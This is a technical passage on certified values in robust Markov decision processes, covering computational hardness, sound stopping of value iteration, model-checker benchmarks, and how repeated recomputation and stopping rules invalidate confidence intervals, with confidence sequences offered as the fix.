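An approximate solution of the inner problem can make the certificate false, because a distribution that is only close to the worst one gives a value that is slightly too high. Solvers for linear and conic programs also compute a dual value, which approaches the minimum from below, so the agent should use the dual value instead.

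### Why shared unknowns make the problem hard

If the same unknown quantity affects several states, the opponent cannot choose separately in each. Parker and colleagues use the example of a vessel in an ocean current. With a rectangular set, the opponent can choose a northward current whenever that would do the most harm and an eastward one a moment later, even if only one current can prevail during the mission. Accounting for the dependence gives a less pessimistic value, but Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved that evaluating even a single policy is NP-hard for general non-rectangular sets.

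A small construction shows where the difficulty comes from. The satisfiability problem, a standard NP-hard problem, asks whether some choice of true and false makes every clause of a logical formula true. A clause might be "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$". Give each variable $x_i$ an unknown probability $\theta_i$ between 0 and 1, and let a run pick one clause at random. The run then passes through one state for each part of the clause. It gets past the state for $x_1$ with probability $1-\theta_1$ and past the state for "not $x_2$" with probability $\theta_2$. It reaches the goal if it gets past all of them, so for this clause the probability is

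$$(1-\theta_1)\,\theta_2\,(1-\theta_3).$$

This is 0 exactly when $\theta_1 = 1$, $\theta_2 = 0$ or $\theta_3 = 1$, and each of these makes the clause true. The worst-case value of the whole model is therefore 0 if some choice satisfies all the clauses, and greater than 0 otherwise. Any method that computes the worst-case value would also solve the satisfiability problem. The difficulty comes entirely from using the same $\theta_i$ in several clauses. If every state had its own unknown probability, the opponent could set each one separately to block the run, and the worst-case value would always be 0.

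In the intermediate case, uncertainty sets are s-rectangular, meaning that unknowns may link the actions within one state but not different states. Suppose route A succeeds with probability $x$ and route B with probability $1-x$, where $x$ lies between 0.1 and 0.9. Always taking the same route guarantees a success probability of only 0.1, but a robot that chooses by tossing a fair coin succeeds with probability 0.5 whatever $x$ is. The best policy may therefore have to randomise. According to Wiesemann and colleagues, evaluating a policy still takes only polynomial time if the set is convex.

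An agent can avoid the computational hardness by enlarging the uncertainty set until it is rectangular. The guaranteed value is then still valid, but lower. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) develops tighter relaxations for models whose states consist of several variables.

*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) studies discounted rewards with rectangular sets given by linear inequalities. One linear program of polynomial size evaluates a fixed policy. Robust policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and switching to better actions, finds an exact solution in polynomial time if the discount factor is fixed. A polynomial-time algorithm for every discount factor would also solve parity games, a class of two-player games on graphs, in polynomial time, and whether that is possible was a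 long-standing open question when the paper appeared.

In their survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes: A Place Where AI and Formal Methods Meet*, Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) say that policy iteration seems to be the preferred method for robust models because it solves fewer inner problems. They know of no extensive experiment that confirms this.

### When it is safe to stop

Value iteration for reachability starts from values at or below the true robust values. Raising the values on the right-hand side of the Bellman equation never lowers the result, so every $V_k$ also stays at or below the true values. Apart from rounding errors, the agent can therefore stop after any iteration and have a valid lower bound.

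The solver must also keep a policy that achieves the bound. Suppose the delivery robot has a third action, "wait", which returns it to the start. After one iteration, route B gives the start a value of 0.67. In the next iteration, waiting also has a value of 0.67, because it leads back to the start. If the solver broke the tie in favour of waiting, the robot would never deliver anything, despite its certificate of 0.67. To prevent this, the solver can store an action for each state and replace it only when another action strictly raises the value. The stored policy then always achieves at least the current lower bound.

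Many programs stop when the values change by less than some small ε, but the remaining error can be much larger than ε. For example, if the agent leaves a state with probability 0.001 per step, half the time to the goal and half the time to failure, the state's true value is 0.5. The first iteration gives 0.0005, so a program with ε = 0.001 stops after that iteration.

The resulting certificate is valid but useless. It would be dangerous if "goal" meant a crash and the user wanted the worst-case probability of a crash. Stopping early is also a problem for the best-case value $U$, because iterating from below then underestimates $U$ and can make a policy look closer to optimal than the data justify.

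With discounting, the change between iterations does bound the error:

$$\max_s |V_k(s) - V(s)| \le \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, \max_s |V_k(s) - V_{k-1}(s)|.$$

Without discounting, the solver needs a second sequence of estimates that starts above the true value and decreases. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) reports that until about a decade ago, value iteration in popular model checkers produced only lower bounds and had no sound stopping rule. The number of iterations needed had a known limit, but it was exponential and far too pessimistic for most models.

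Cycles keep the upper sequence from converging. If the robot's start state begins with an upper value of 1, waiting preserves that value, so the upper bound never falls to 0.67. Brázdil and colleagues identify end components, such as this waiting loop, as the only cause of this problem. The usual remedy is to merge each end component into a single state and remove the actions that stay inside it. With "wait" removed, the upper bound drops to 0.67 in one iteration. The solver can then stop when the two sequences are within ε of each other.

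Optimistic value iteration saves some of this work. It iterates from below, guesses an upper bound slightly above the current values, and then checks the guess with a few more updates.

*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) handles cycles by multiplying each upper update by a factor α < 1. This forces the values down, but without a correction they can fall below the true values. For example, a state that moves to the goal or to failure with probability 0.5 each would get an "upper bound" of 0.5α, when its true value is 0.5. Merging end components avoids this problem.

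### When a lower bound is zero

Merging is correct only if the opponent cannot remove transitions from the graph, which it can do when an interval starts at 0. Suppose a robot can leave a building from the left room with a 0.3 chance of success or from the right room with a 0.8 chance, and it also has an action that takes it to one of the two rooms at random. If each room has a probability of at least 0.01, the robot can repeat the action until it is in the right room, so both rooms are worth 0.8. If the lower bound is 0, the opponent can send it to the left room every time, so the left room is worth only 0.3. A solver that merged the two rooms would still certify 0.8 for both, which is false for the left room if the right room really is unreachable from there.

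Such zeros are common with Hoeffding intervals. Route B's interval had a half-width of about 0.15 after 100 tries, so even a successor that the agent has seen 14 times gets a lower bound of 0. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound is positive after a single occurrence, so it also preserves the graph much earlier. A successor that the agent knows is possible but has never seen still needs a positive floor, like the one Suilen and colleagues use.

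If zeros remain, only the upper bound needs extra work. In every iteration, the method in *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) uses the current lower values to guess where the opponent could trap the agent, then reduces the upper values in that region to the value of its best exit. The method covers maximum total reward and shortest-path problems with polytopic sets. For some other objectives, it may have to enumerate the possible supports, whose number can grow exponentially.

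### Solvers and their speed

A common way to solve a robust MDP is to write out the game between agent and opponent, with one move for every corner of every uncertainty set. Meggendorfer and colleagues avoid this by solving the inner problem within each update. Their prototype, built on the model checker PET, handles intervals, linear constraints, and L1, L2 and L∞ balls. If the support is fixed, it computes both a lower and an upper bound on the value.

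On a frozen-lake grid of 15 by 15 cells, the prototype took less than a second, while an earlier program that builds the whole game took 136 seconds. On a 100 by 100 grid, the prototype took 6 seconds, and the earlier program did not finish within 15 minutes. Part of the difference is due to the prototype being written in Java and the earlier program in Python. The tests concerned long-run average reward rather than reachability.

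The comparison with PRISM, an established model checker, is more informative about the price of a sound upper bound. PRISM also uses value iteration on intervals without building the game, but it stops when the values barely change. The prototype ran until its bounds were within $10^{-6}$ of each other. Solving times in seconds were:

| Model | States | Prototype, both bounds | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
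| firewire | 46,878 | 78 | 111 |
| frozenlake | 22,500 | 52 | 25 |
| lake_swarm | 20,736 | 60 | 68 |
| brp | 217,155 | 88 | 40 |

The guarantee increased runtime by at most a factor of 2.2 on these four models, and PRISM's results agreed with the prototype's. The prototype also solved a model with 1.46 million states in 32 seconds using norm balls, which no competing tool could handle.

PRISM is probably the easiest tool to start with. As its manual page *Uncertain Models* explains, the user writes an interval in place of a probability. A query then specifies separately whether to maximise or minimise over policies and over the probabilities. Storm, another widely used model checker, also supports interval MDPs. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) shows how to call it from Python, which makes it convenient for a learning loop. IntervalMDP.jl, a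 Julia package, focuses on parallel computation. In the tests by Meggendorfer and colleagues, it ran out of memory while loading each of the four models above, possibly because it needs the full model written out explicitly.

After every batch of runs, a learning agent solves a model very similar to the previous one, and it can sometimes reuse the previous solution. If the new uncertainty set lies inside the old one, the old values are still valid lower bounds, and the iteration can continue from them with the stored policy. If an interval now includes probabilities it previously excluded, the old values may be too high, and the solver has to start again from zero.

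## Why recomputing a certificate can void its guarantee

The proof that a certificate holds covers only one uncertainty set, built from sample sizes that the agent fixed in advance. A user who sees a new certificate after every batch of runs and then decides whether to stop needs a stronger guarantee than this proof provides.

Let $I_n$ be the interval for a transition probability $p$ after $n$ samples. A fixed-time interval satisfies

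$$\text{for every } n:\quad \Pr[\,p \in I_n\,] \ge 1-\delta,$$

while a confidence sequence satisfies

$$\Pr[\,\text{for every } n:\ p \in I_n\,] \ge 1-\delta.$$

Suppose 1,000 robots each learn the same environment from scratch with δ = 0.05. Under the first statement, on average at most 50 of them have a false interval after 100 samples, and at most 50 after 200 samples. These may be different robots, so on average up to 100 may have a false interval at one time or the other. Under the second statement, on average at most 50 robots ever have a false interval, however often they recompute it.

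### How fast the error grows

Medical statisticians faced this problem in clinical trials, where researchers want to check the results as patients come in. In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how often someone who tests after every new observation eventually rejects a true hypothesis. Their results also apply to confidence intervals, because a test at the 5% level rejects the true value exactly when the matching 95% interval misses it.

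Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli’s* (2014) repeated the calculation for a fair coin with 10,000 simulations per setting, and nearly all the results agreed with the 1969 values to the first significant figure. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the corresponding rates for normally distributed measurements with equally spaced looks. The chance of at least one false rejection is:

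| Looks at the 5% level | Normal measurements | Fair coin, one look per toss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 6% |
| 20 | 25% | 10% |
| 50 | 32% | 17% |
| 100 | 37% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 53% | not simulated |
| No limit | 100% | not simulated |

Looking at the data just twice raises the error rate for normal measurements to 8%. The rates for the coin are lower because the number of heads is a whole number, which keeps the true error rate of each test below 5%. With fewer than six tosses, even getting all heads does not lead to rejection.

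The total error grows more slowly than the number of looks because successive looks share most of their data. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis* recounts his finding that ten looks at the 1.07% level keep the total error at 5%. Dividing the 5% equally would allow only 0.5% per look.

### Why every standard interval eventually misses

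Kueffner and colleagues prove that the 100% in the last row is not peculiar to these tests. Their Lemma 1 covers any fixed-time interval that contains the observed frequency $\hat p$ and whose maximum width shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/n}$. Hoeffding, empirical Bernstein and Clopper–Pearson intervals all meet these conditions. For every small enough δ, there is then a transition probability for which the chance that all the intervals are correct is zero. The proof uses a fair coin, $p = 1/2$:

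1. If $I_n$ contains both $\hat p$ and $p$, their distance is at most the width of the interval. For large $n$ this is at most $C/\sqrt n$, where $C$ depends on δ but not on $n$.
2. The law of the iterated logarithm describes how far a running average strays from its mean. For a fair coin, the distance $|\hat p - 1/2|$ comes close to $\sqrt{\ln\ln n/(2n)}$ infinitely often, with probability 1.
3. Since $\ln\ln n$ grows without limit, the distance exceeds $C/\sqrt n$ infinitely often. Each time, the interval misses $p$.

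This doesn't establish how soon the misses come, and $\ln\ln n$ grows extremely slowly. For a rough estimate, we can find where the distance in step 2 equals the Hoeffding half-width $\sqrt{\ln(2/\alpha)/(2n)}$, where α is the error allowed for the interval. This happens at $n = e^{2/\alpha}$, which is about 2 × 10¹⁷ samples for α = 0.05. For an ordinary 5% test on normal data, the same calculation gives about 920 observations, which is consistent with the 53% in the table at 1,000 looks. An unlucky streak can cause a miss much earlier.

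### From a missed interval to a false report

A false interval does damage only if the agent reports it, so the interval that matters is the one the agent has when it stops sampling. After each sample, the agent uses a stopping rule to decide from the data so far whether to stop. Kueffner and colleagues show that the intervals are correct at all sample sizes simultaneously with probability 1 − δ if and only if the final interval is correct with probability 1 − δ under every stopping rule.

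One direction is immediate, since an interval that is correct at all sample sizes is correct at the one where the agent stops. For the other, consider the rule "stop as soon as the interval misses $p$". If the interval misses $p$ at any sample size, this rule ends with a false interval. The agent cannot apply the rule because it does not know $p$, but an ordinary stopping rule can sometimes have the same effect.

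The counterexample has two steps. The first succeeds with probability $p$ and the second always succeeds, so the probability of reaching the goal is $p$. The agent estimates the steps separately, and it keeps sampling the first but samples the second so rarely that its interval stays at [0, 1]. The interval for the value is then $[0, u]$, where $u$ is the upper bound for the first step. The agent stops when this interval is narrower than ε. If ε equals $p$, it stops exactly when $u < p$, so the interval for the first step is wrong when it stops. By the law of the iterated logarithm, this eventually happens with probability 1, and the agent ends with a value interval that excludes the true value $p$.

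The example is contrived because it needs ε to match the unknown $p$ and an agent that resets nearly every run after the first step. An agent that knows the support would also infer that the second step cannot fail, although giving that step a tiny probability of failure would remove this objection. Only the upper bound is false, since the lower bound of 0 still holds. The example therefore refutes the claim that the reported interval contains the value, but it does not produce a false certificate, which can happen when a user stops once the certificate reaches a required level.

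Kueffner and colleagues say that the correctness proofs in six earlier works reuse the whole error budget in every round. One of these works is by Suilen and colleagues, and two of the others each share an author with the Kueffner paper. The proofs implicitly assume that the probability of error, given that the algorithm has stopped, equals the probability of error in any one round. Ashok and colleagues are the exception, because they divide the budget over the rounds.

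Suilen and colleagues divide the allowed error probability among the transitions but not among the updates. This is enough to guarantee the result of a single update with sample sizes set in advance, but not the final result when the user keeps updating until satisfied.

The reported numbers may still be right even if the proof is flawed. Kueffner and colleagues concede that they found no case in which the existing implementations with Hoeffding intervals fail reliably, because these intervals are conservative. For a fair coin and a large sample, a Hoeffding interval with α = 0.05 misses the true probability only about 0.7% of the time. The total error over seven looks therefore stays below 5%, and an agent that doubles its data between looks can go from 1,000 samples to 64,000 in seven looks. At α = 0.0001, which is more typical for a transition in a large model, the true error is about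 12 times smaller than the allowed error.

Clopper–Pearson intervals have much less slack than Hoeffding intervals. Kueffner and colleagues cite a 2010 analysis by Frey, which found that stopping with reused Clopper–Pearson intervals is unsound for certain parameters. Replacing Hoeffding with Clopper–Pearson is good for a single computation, but in a loop that reuses its budget, it removes the slack that was hiding the error.

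### Which stopping rules do harm

Stopping at a preset sample size preserves the guarantee. Stopping at a preset interval width also preserves it when there is one unknown probability and the agent uses a Hoeffding interval. The half-width then depends only on the sample size $n$, so the agent could calculate the final $n$ before sampling. The agent must measure the width before truncating the interval to $[0, 1]$, because truncation makes the width depend on the data. Kueffner and colleagues introduce the problem with an example of one unknown probability and a preset width, but stopping this way doesn't void the guarantee for untruncated Hoeffding intervals.

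With Clopper–Pearson intervals the same rule does harm, because they are narrower when $\hat p$ is close to 0 or 1. Suppose the robot drives only route B, whose true success rate is 0.80, and stops once its interval is at most 0.2 wide. It allows an error of 0.05, half for each end. There are two ways to end with a false certificate:

- All of the first 17 tries succeed, which has probability 0.0225. The interval is [0.805, 1], so the robot stops and certifies 0.805.
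- There is exactly one failure in 26 tries, and it comes among the first 17. This has probability 0.0128. The interval is [0.804, 0.999], and the robot certifies 0.804.

The certificate is therefore false with probability 0.035, which exceeds the 0.025 allowed for the lower end. The rule stops early after a lucky start and collects more data after an ordinary one.

Hoeffding intervals lose their protection as soon as the value combines several unknowns. If a run must pass two steps with observed success rates $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$, and both intervals have half-width $c$, the interval for the value has width

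$$(\hat p_1 + c)(\hat p_2 + c) - (\hat p_1 - c)(\hat p_2 - c) = 2c(\hat p_1 + \hat p_2).$$

The width is smaller when the estimates are low, so the agent tends to stop when it has underestimated the value, which makes the upper bound more likely to be too low. If the goal is instead to get at least one success from two attempts, the width is $2c(2 - \hat p_1 - \hat p_2)$, which is smaller when the estimates are high. The agent then tends to stop when it has overestimated the value, so the certificate is more likely to be too high.

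Stopping when the certified value passes a threshold is the most natural rule and the most dangerous for a certificate. Suppose a customer demands a success rate above 0.80, and route B's true rate is exactly 0.80. Every certificate above 0.80 is false, so the rule can only end in a false report. For intervals covered by Lemma 1, the law of the iterated logarithm implies that it will eventually do so. Normal measurements give an idea of how quickly this happens. Over 1,000 looks, the interval misses the true value at one end or the other with probability 0.53, so by symmetry the lower end is too high at some point with probability at least 0.26, compared with an allowed error of 0.025 for that end.

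Reporting the first certificate that passes the threshold does the most harm when the policy's true rate is just below it. Any report is false when the true rate is below the threshold, but a report becomes less likely as the rate falls further. If the true rate is well above the threshold, the first certificate to pass will usually be true.

Suilen and colleagues include this rule as an option in their algorithm, which can stop automatically once the worst-case value meets a threshold in the user's specification. Someone who watches the certificates and stops when satisfied follows the same rule informally. Reporting the highest certificate from all rounds has a similar effect, because it favours the round with the luckiest data.

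### Random visit counts

The number of visits to each state and action is random even if the agent computes only a single certificate after a preset number of trajectories.

A robot tries to get through a door that opens with probability 1/2 at each try. If the door stays shut, the robot remains in the same state and tries again until it gets through, which ends the run. After $m$ runs, the door has opened exactly $m$ times, but the number of tries is random. The binomial formulas assume a fixed number of tries and a random number of openings. After a single run with $N$ tries, the observed frequency of opening is $1/N$, which averages $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ rather than 0.5. After 100 runs, the average is about 0.5025, so the bias shrinks with more data.

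In this case, Clopper–Pearson and Hoeffding intervals remain valid because the chance of needing at least $n$ tries, or at most $n$, is never larger than the binomial probability in the formula. But proving this requires a separate argument, which does not apply to an agent that chooses its actions in response to the data.

An optimistic explorer, for example, stops driving route A when A's upper bound falls below B's. After a lucky streak on A, it keeps trying the route and corrects the estimate, but after an unlucky streak it may stop sampling A and leave the estimate too low. The agent applies this threshold rule even when the user has fixed the number of runs. The main risk is that A's upper bound is too low, which would undermine the guarantee that the chosen policy is close to optimal.

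Suilen and colleagues use the Markov property to justify splitting trajectories into independent experiments, and cite a 2008 analysis by Strehl and Littman. One can picture each state-action pair as having a list of all its future outcomes, drawn in advance. The entries in each list are independent draws from the same distribution. On its $i$-th visit to a pair, the agent reads the $i$-th entry. By the Markov property, this produces runs with exactly the same probabilities as the real environment. The agent's choices and earlier outcomes affect only how far down each list it reads.

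For any fixed $n$, the first $n$ entries are therefore independent, and the usual interval computed from them is valid. However, the agent stops reading at a random position that may depend on the entries, so the list argument alone does not show that the interval computed at that position is valid.

A union bound over the possible counts restores the guarantee. If the agent can make at most $T$ visits, the bound gives each count from 1 to $T$ an error probability of α/$T$. With probability at least 1 − α, the intervals at all these counts are correct, including the one where the agent stops. The reinforcement learning algorithm UCRL2 uses a union bound of this kind. For route B, with 82 successes in 100 tries and α = 0.025, allowing for up to 1,000 tries lowers the Hoeffding certificate from 0.67 to 0.58. The same bound lets the robot recompute the certificate after every try up to the thousandth.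 Confidence sequences also allow this but lower the certificate less.

### Reading published curves

Papers on robust learning often plot the certificate against the number of trajectories. A curve labelled "99.9% confidence" might mean that each point is correct with probability 0.999, or that all points are correct simultaneously with probability 0.999. The proofs in two papers by Schnitzer, Abate and Parker support at most the first reading.

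*Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) describes its guarantee as "anytime", but also as holding "after any fixed number of samples". The method takes the data set as given and divides the error probability only among the transitions or distributions it learns. The main guarantee covers a single learned model, while the paper's curves, at a confidence of 0.9999, show a series of models learned from growing data. The 2026 paper by Schnitzer and colleagues proves its theorem for a fixed data set of independent samples and divides the error probability among the distinct expressions for the transition probabilities. Its curves use a confidence of 0.999. Neither proof reserves any error probability for repeated updates.

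Random visit counts weaken the guarantee even when it is read as applying only to a single point. Schnitzer and colleagues treat the number of times a transition occurs as binomial, with the number of visits as the number of trials. This is correct if the agent can sample each state-action pair directly a preset number of times, but not in general if the data come from trajectories, as the door example shows.

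If each point on the curve is valid on its own, a reader can get a joint guarantee for a few points chosen in advance by adding their error probabilities. Twenty such points are all correct with probability at least 0.998 in the 2025 paper and 0.98 in the 2026 paper. This method does not work for a point chosen because the curve first reaches a desired level there, since choosing it that way applies the threshold rule.

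The experiments in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* cannot show whether recomputed certificates keep their stated error rate. Each curve averages ten random seeds, so a false certificate in one run could be hidden by the others. Even if the ten runs were plotted separately and every curve stayed below the true performance, ten runs would be too few to confirm an error rate of one in 10,000. The curves are more reliable for comparing methods, because every method reuses its error budget in the same way.

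## Keeping the certificate valid at every update

To keep a certificate valid at every update, the agent can either keep its fixed-time intervals and divide the error budget among the updates, or switch to a confidence sequence. Below, α is the error probability that the agent allows for one transition, and the examples use α = 0.05 unless stated otherwise.

### Dividing the budget over a schedule

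Ashok and colleagues' algorithm alternates between sampling a batch of runs and recomputing the bounds on the value. It allows an error probability of δ/2 for the first recomputation, δ/4 for the second, δ/8 for the third, and so on. These probabilities add up to δ, so by the union bound all the recomputed bounds are simultaneously correct with probability at least 1 − δ.

The drawback is that late updates get almost no share. As *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables* (2020) points out, halving produces intervals with essentially 100% confidence at large sample sizes, and such intervals are wide. Suppose the agent updates after every $b$ new samples of an action. At the $i$-th update it has $n = bi$ samples and an allowed error of $\alpha/2^i$, so the Hoeffding half-width is

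$$c_i = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha) + i\ln 2}{2bi}} \;\longrightarrow\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln 2}{2b}}.$$

The number of samples and the logarithm both grow in proportion to $i$, so they cancel. With 100 new samples per update, the half-width never falls below 0.059. With one new sample per update, the limit is 0.59, which is useless. Kueffner and colleagues prove that the same failure occurs for all the standard intervals whenever the updates are evenly spaced and the shares shrink exponentially.

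Ashok and colleagues prove that their interval is valid for any batch sizes but becomes as narrow as the user wants only for suitable ones. The batch sizes in their proof require an infeasible number of runs. Their experiments used batches of 10,000 runs. At that size, the limit is a negligible 0.006 for an action that every run takes once, but 0.059 for an action that one run in a hundred reaches.

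After 30 minutes, their bounds were less than 0.1 apart on all 16 test problems when the algorithm knew the number of successors of each action, and on 6 of them when it knew only a minimum transition probability. Kueffner and colleagues later found that the code did not distribute the error budget properly, so the method as described might not achieve these figures.

Halving is one example of a general scheme. The agent chooses a grid of sample sizes $n_1 < n_2 < \dots$ and shares $\alpha_1, \alpha_2, \dots$ that add up to at most α, both before seeing any data. If $I_n(\alpha_i)$ is a fixed-time interval with error probability $\alpha_i$, then

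$$\Pr[\,\text{for every } i:\ p \in I_{n_i}(\alpha_i)\,] \ge 1-\alpha.$$

Kueffner and colleagues prove this with a union bound over the grid. Their version also handles random visit counts, because it assigns shares to fixed positions in an action's list of outcomes, where the fixed-time guarantee applies. Ashok and colleagues instead assign shares to rounds, and the number of samples an action has in a given round is random.

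The grid and the shares together determine how fast the intervals shrink. For large $n$, the maximum width behaves as follows, up to a constant factor:

| Sample sizes with an update | Shares proportional to $1/i^2$ | Shares proportional to $1/2^i$ |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced: 100, 200, 300, … | $\sqrt{\ln n / n}$ | does not shrink to 0 |
| Quadratic: 100, 400, 900, … | $\sqrt{\ln n / n}$ | $n^{-1/4}$ |
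| Doubling: 100, 200, 400, … | $\sqrt{\ln\ln n / n}$ | $\sqrt{\ln n / n}$ |

These rates describe the long run, and halving may suit an agent that makes few updates. Squared spending gives the $i$-th update a share of $6\alpha/(\pi^2 i^2)$. Halving gives a larger share from the second update to the fifth, and a smaller share from the sixth onwards.

Updating at every single sample is expensive even with squared spending. After 1,000 samples, a Hoeffding interval for one preset look has a half-width of

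$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2{,}000}} \approx 0.043.$$

With squared spending at every sample, the thousandth update has a share of 0.00000003 and a half-width of 0.095. With a single preset look, the agent would reach that half-width after about 205 samples, so it is using nearly five times as many. To reach 0.043 under squared spending, it needs about 5,840 samples.

A sparser grid of updates widens the intervals less. If the agent looks at 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 samples and keeps doubling, the fourth look has a half-width of 0.059 with squared spending and 0.057 with halving. But the agent must then wait until 2,000 samples for the next improvement. The union bound is looser than necessary here because it doesn't account for how much data neighbouring updates share.

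### Ville's inequality

A confidence sequence uses the connection between successive sample sizes. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea back at least to Darling and Robbins in 1967. Other authors call confidence sequences "always-valid" or "anytime" confidence intervals.

Most constructions rest on an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 euro, plays only fair games and never goes into debt. If $M_n$ is the gambler's wealth after $n$ rounds, then

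$$\Pr[\,M_n \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } n\,] \le \alpha.$$

For example, the chance of ever reaching 20 euros is at most 1 in 20. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20 euros. Stopping cannot make fair games profitable, so the expected final wealth is at most 1 euro. If the chance were above 1 in 20, the expected final wealth would exceed 1 euro.

A process like this, which starts at 1, never goes negative and has an expected change of zero in every round, is called a test martingale. If the expected change can be zero or negative, the process is a test supermartingale, and the inequality still holds.

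Hoeffding's inequality comes from a process of this kind. Let $x_i$ be 1 if the $i$-th sample leads to the successor of interest and 0 otherwise. For any fixed $\lambda > 0$, the product of the factors $\exp(\lambda(x_i - p) - \lambda^2/8)$ is a test supermartingale. Applying Ville's inequality with α/2 and rearranging gives, for all $n$ at once,

$$\hat p - p < \frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{\lambda n} + \frac{\lambda}{8},$$

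and the same argument bounds the error in the other direction. With $\lambda = \sqrt{8\ln(2/\alpha)/1000}$, the bound at 1,000 samples equals the ordinary Hoeffding half-width of 0.043. The guarantee at all other sample sizes therefore costs nothing at the planned one. But the bound can never fall below λ/8, which is 0.021 here, so it suits a user who has a planned sample size and wants only the freedom to stop somewhat earlier or later.

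Howard and colleagues remove this limit by "stitching". They divide the sample sizes into periods that each end at a fixed multiple of where they began, choose a good λ for each period, and divide α among the periods. The union bound then covers about ten periods up to 1,000 samples if the multiple is 2, instead of 1,000 separate updates. A smooth curve over the pieces gives a closed formula. For 0/1 data it is

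$$\hat p \pm 0.85\sqrt{\frac{\ln\ln(2n) + 0.72\ln(10.4/\alpha)}{n}},$$

which has a half-width of 0.065 at 1,000 samples. No confidence sequence can shrink at a faster rate than $\sqrt{\ln\ln n/n}$, because of the law of the iterated logarithm.

The optimal rate is less important than it sounds, since $\ln\ln n$ is only about 5.2 even when $n = 10^{80}$. Howard and colleagues recommend the stitched formula only where a simple formula is essential. One alternative is to average the gambler's wealth over many values of λ, which gives another test supermartingale. With weights from a normal distribution, the half-width for 0/1 data is

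$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{4}\,\ln\frac{n+m}{\alpha^2 m}},$$

where the user sets $m$ in advance to determine where the bound is tightest. With $m = 125$, the half-width at 1,000 samples is 0.048. This normal mixture shrinks at the slower rate $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$, but with $m = 125$ it is narrower than the stitched interval from about 90 samples to about 100 million. Below 90 samples, the stitched interval is narrower.

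### Betting against a candidate probability

*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) turns the gambling picture into a general method. For every candidate $q$ between 0 and 1, a gambler bets against the claim that the true probability is $q$, under rules that make the game fair if the claim is true. The agent discards $q$ once the gambler's wealth reaches 1/α. If $q$ is the true probability, the chance that the agent ever discards it is at most α, by Ville's inequality. The agent needs no union bound over the infinitely many candidates, because the interval is wrong only if the agent discards the true one.

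The gambler may base each bet on everything seen so far, but not on the next outcome. Better bets rule out false candidates sooner, which gives narrower intervals. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes that Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals are special cases of this method. The Hoeffding gambler loses money on average even when the candidate is true, which makes the interval wider than necessary.

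For a transition, which either leads to the successor or does not, Kueffner and colleagues use a game without this loss. Let $\tilde p_{i-1}$ be a prediction of the probability made from the first $i-1$ samples. The wealth of the gambler betting against $q$ is

$$M_n(q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\tilde p_{i-1}^{\,x_i}(1-\tilde p_{i-1})^{1-x_i}}{q^{x_i}(1-q)^{1-x_i}}.$$

Each factor is a likelihood ratio: the probability that the prediction gave to the observed outcome, divided by the probability that $q$ gave to it. If $q$ is the true probability, the average factor is

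$$q\cdot\frac{\tilde p}{q} + (1-q)\cdot\frac{1-\tilde p}{1-q} = 1,$$

so the game is fair whatever the prediction.

The prediction should never be exactly 0 or 1. If the gambler uses the average so far, the prediction is 1 after an initial success, and the first failure multiplies the wealth by 0. The wealth then stays at 0 for every candidate, so the agent can't discard any more of them. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas avoid this by adding an imaginary observation of 1/2 to their running averages. The "Beta test" of Kueffner and colleagues, with its default settings, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so the prediction after $k$ successes in $n$ tries is $(k+1)/(n+2)$.

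Suppose the delivery robot takes route B five times and fails only on the fourth. With α = 0.05, it discards a candidate once the wealth reaches 20.

| Try | Outcome | Predicted success rate | Wealth against $q = 0.5$ | Wealth against $q = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 1/2 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 2 | success | 2/3 | 1.33 | 8.33 |
| 3 | success | 3/4 | 2.00 | 31.25 |
| 4 | failure | 4/5 | 0.80 | 7.81 |
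| 5 | success | 2/3 | 1.07 | 26.04 |

The robot discards 0.2 after the third try. The failure then brings the wealth back below 20, but the robot can keep 0.2 excluded because the guarantee covers all sample sizes at once. In general, the agent can intersect all the intervals it has computed so far. Its certificate then never falls, and each uncertainty set lies inside the previous one, so the solver can continue from the values it already has. If the intersection becomes empty, one of the intervals was wrong or the environment has changed.

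The Beta test doesn't need the order of the outcomes, because the product simplifies to

$$M_n(q) = \frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!\;q^k(1-q)^{n-k}}.$$

The logarithm of this expression is convex in $q$ and has its minimum at the observed frequency. The remaining candidates therefore form an interval, and the agent can find each end by bisection, repeatedly halving the range that contains it.

Route B succeeded in 82 of 100 tries. At the robot's allowance of α = 0.025 per route, the Beta test gives the interval [0.66, 0.93], so the robot can certify 0.66 and keep sampling indefinitely. Squared spending at every try would give a Hoeffding certificate of only 0.55. The original certificate was slightly higher, at 0.67, but was valid at only one preset sample size. If a customer demands a success rate above 0.80 and B's true rate is exactly 0.80, the chance that the robot ever issues a false certificate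 for B is now at most 0.025.

The half-widths below are for α = 0.05 when half the tries succeed:

| Method | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, one preset look | 0.136 | 0.043 | 0.014 |
| Hoeffding, squared spending at every sample | 0.259 | 0.095 | 0.034 |
| Single λ, chosen for 1,000 samples | 0.236 | 0.043 | 0.024 |
| Stitched formula | 0.200 | 0.065 | 0.021 |
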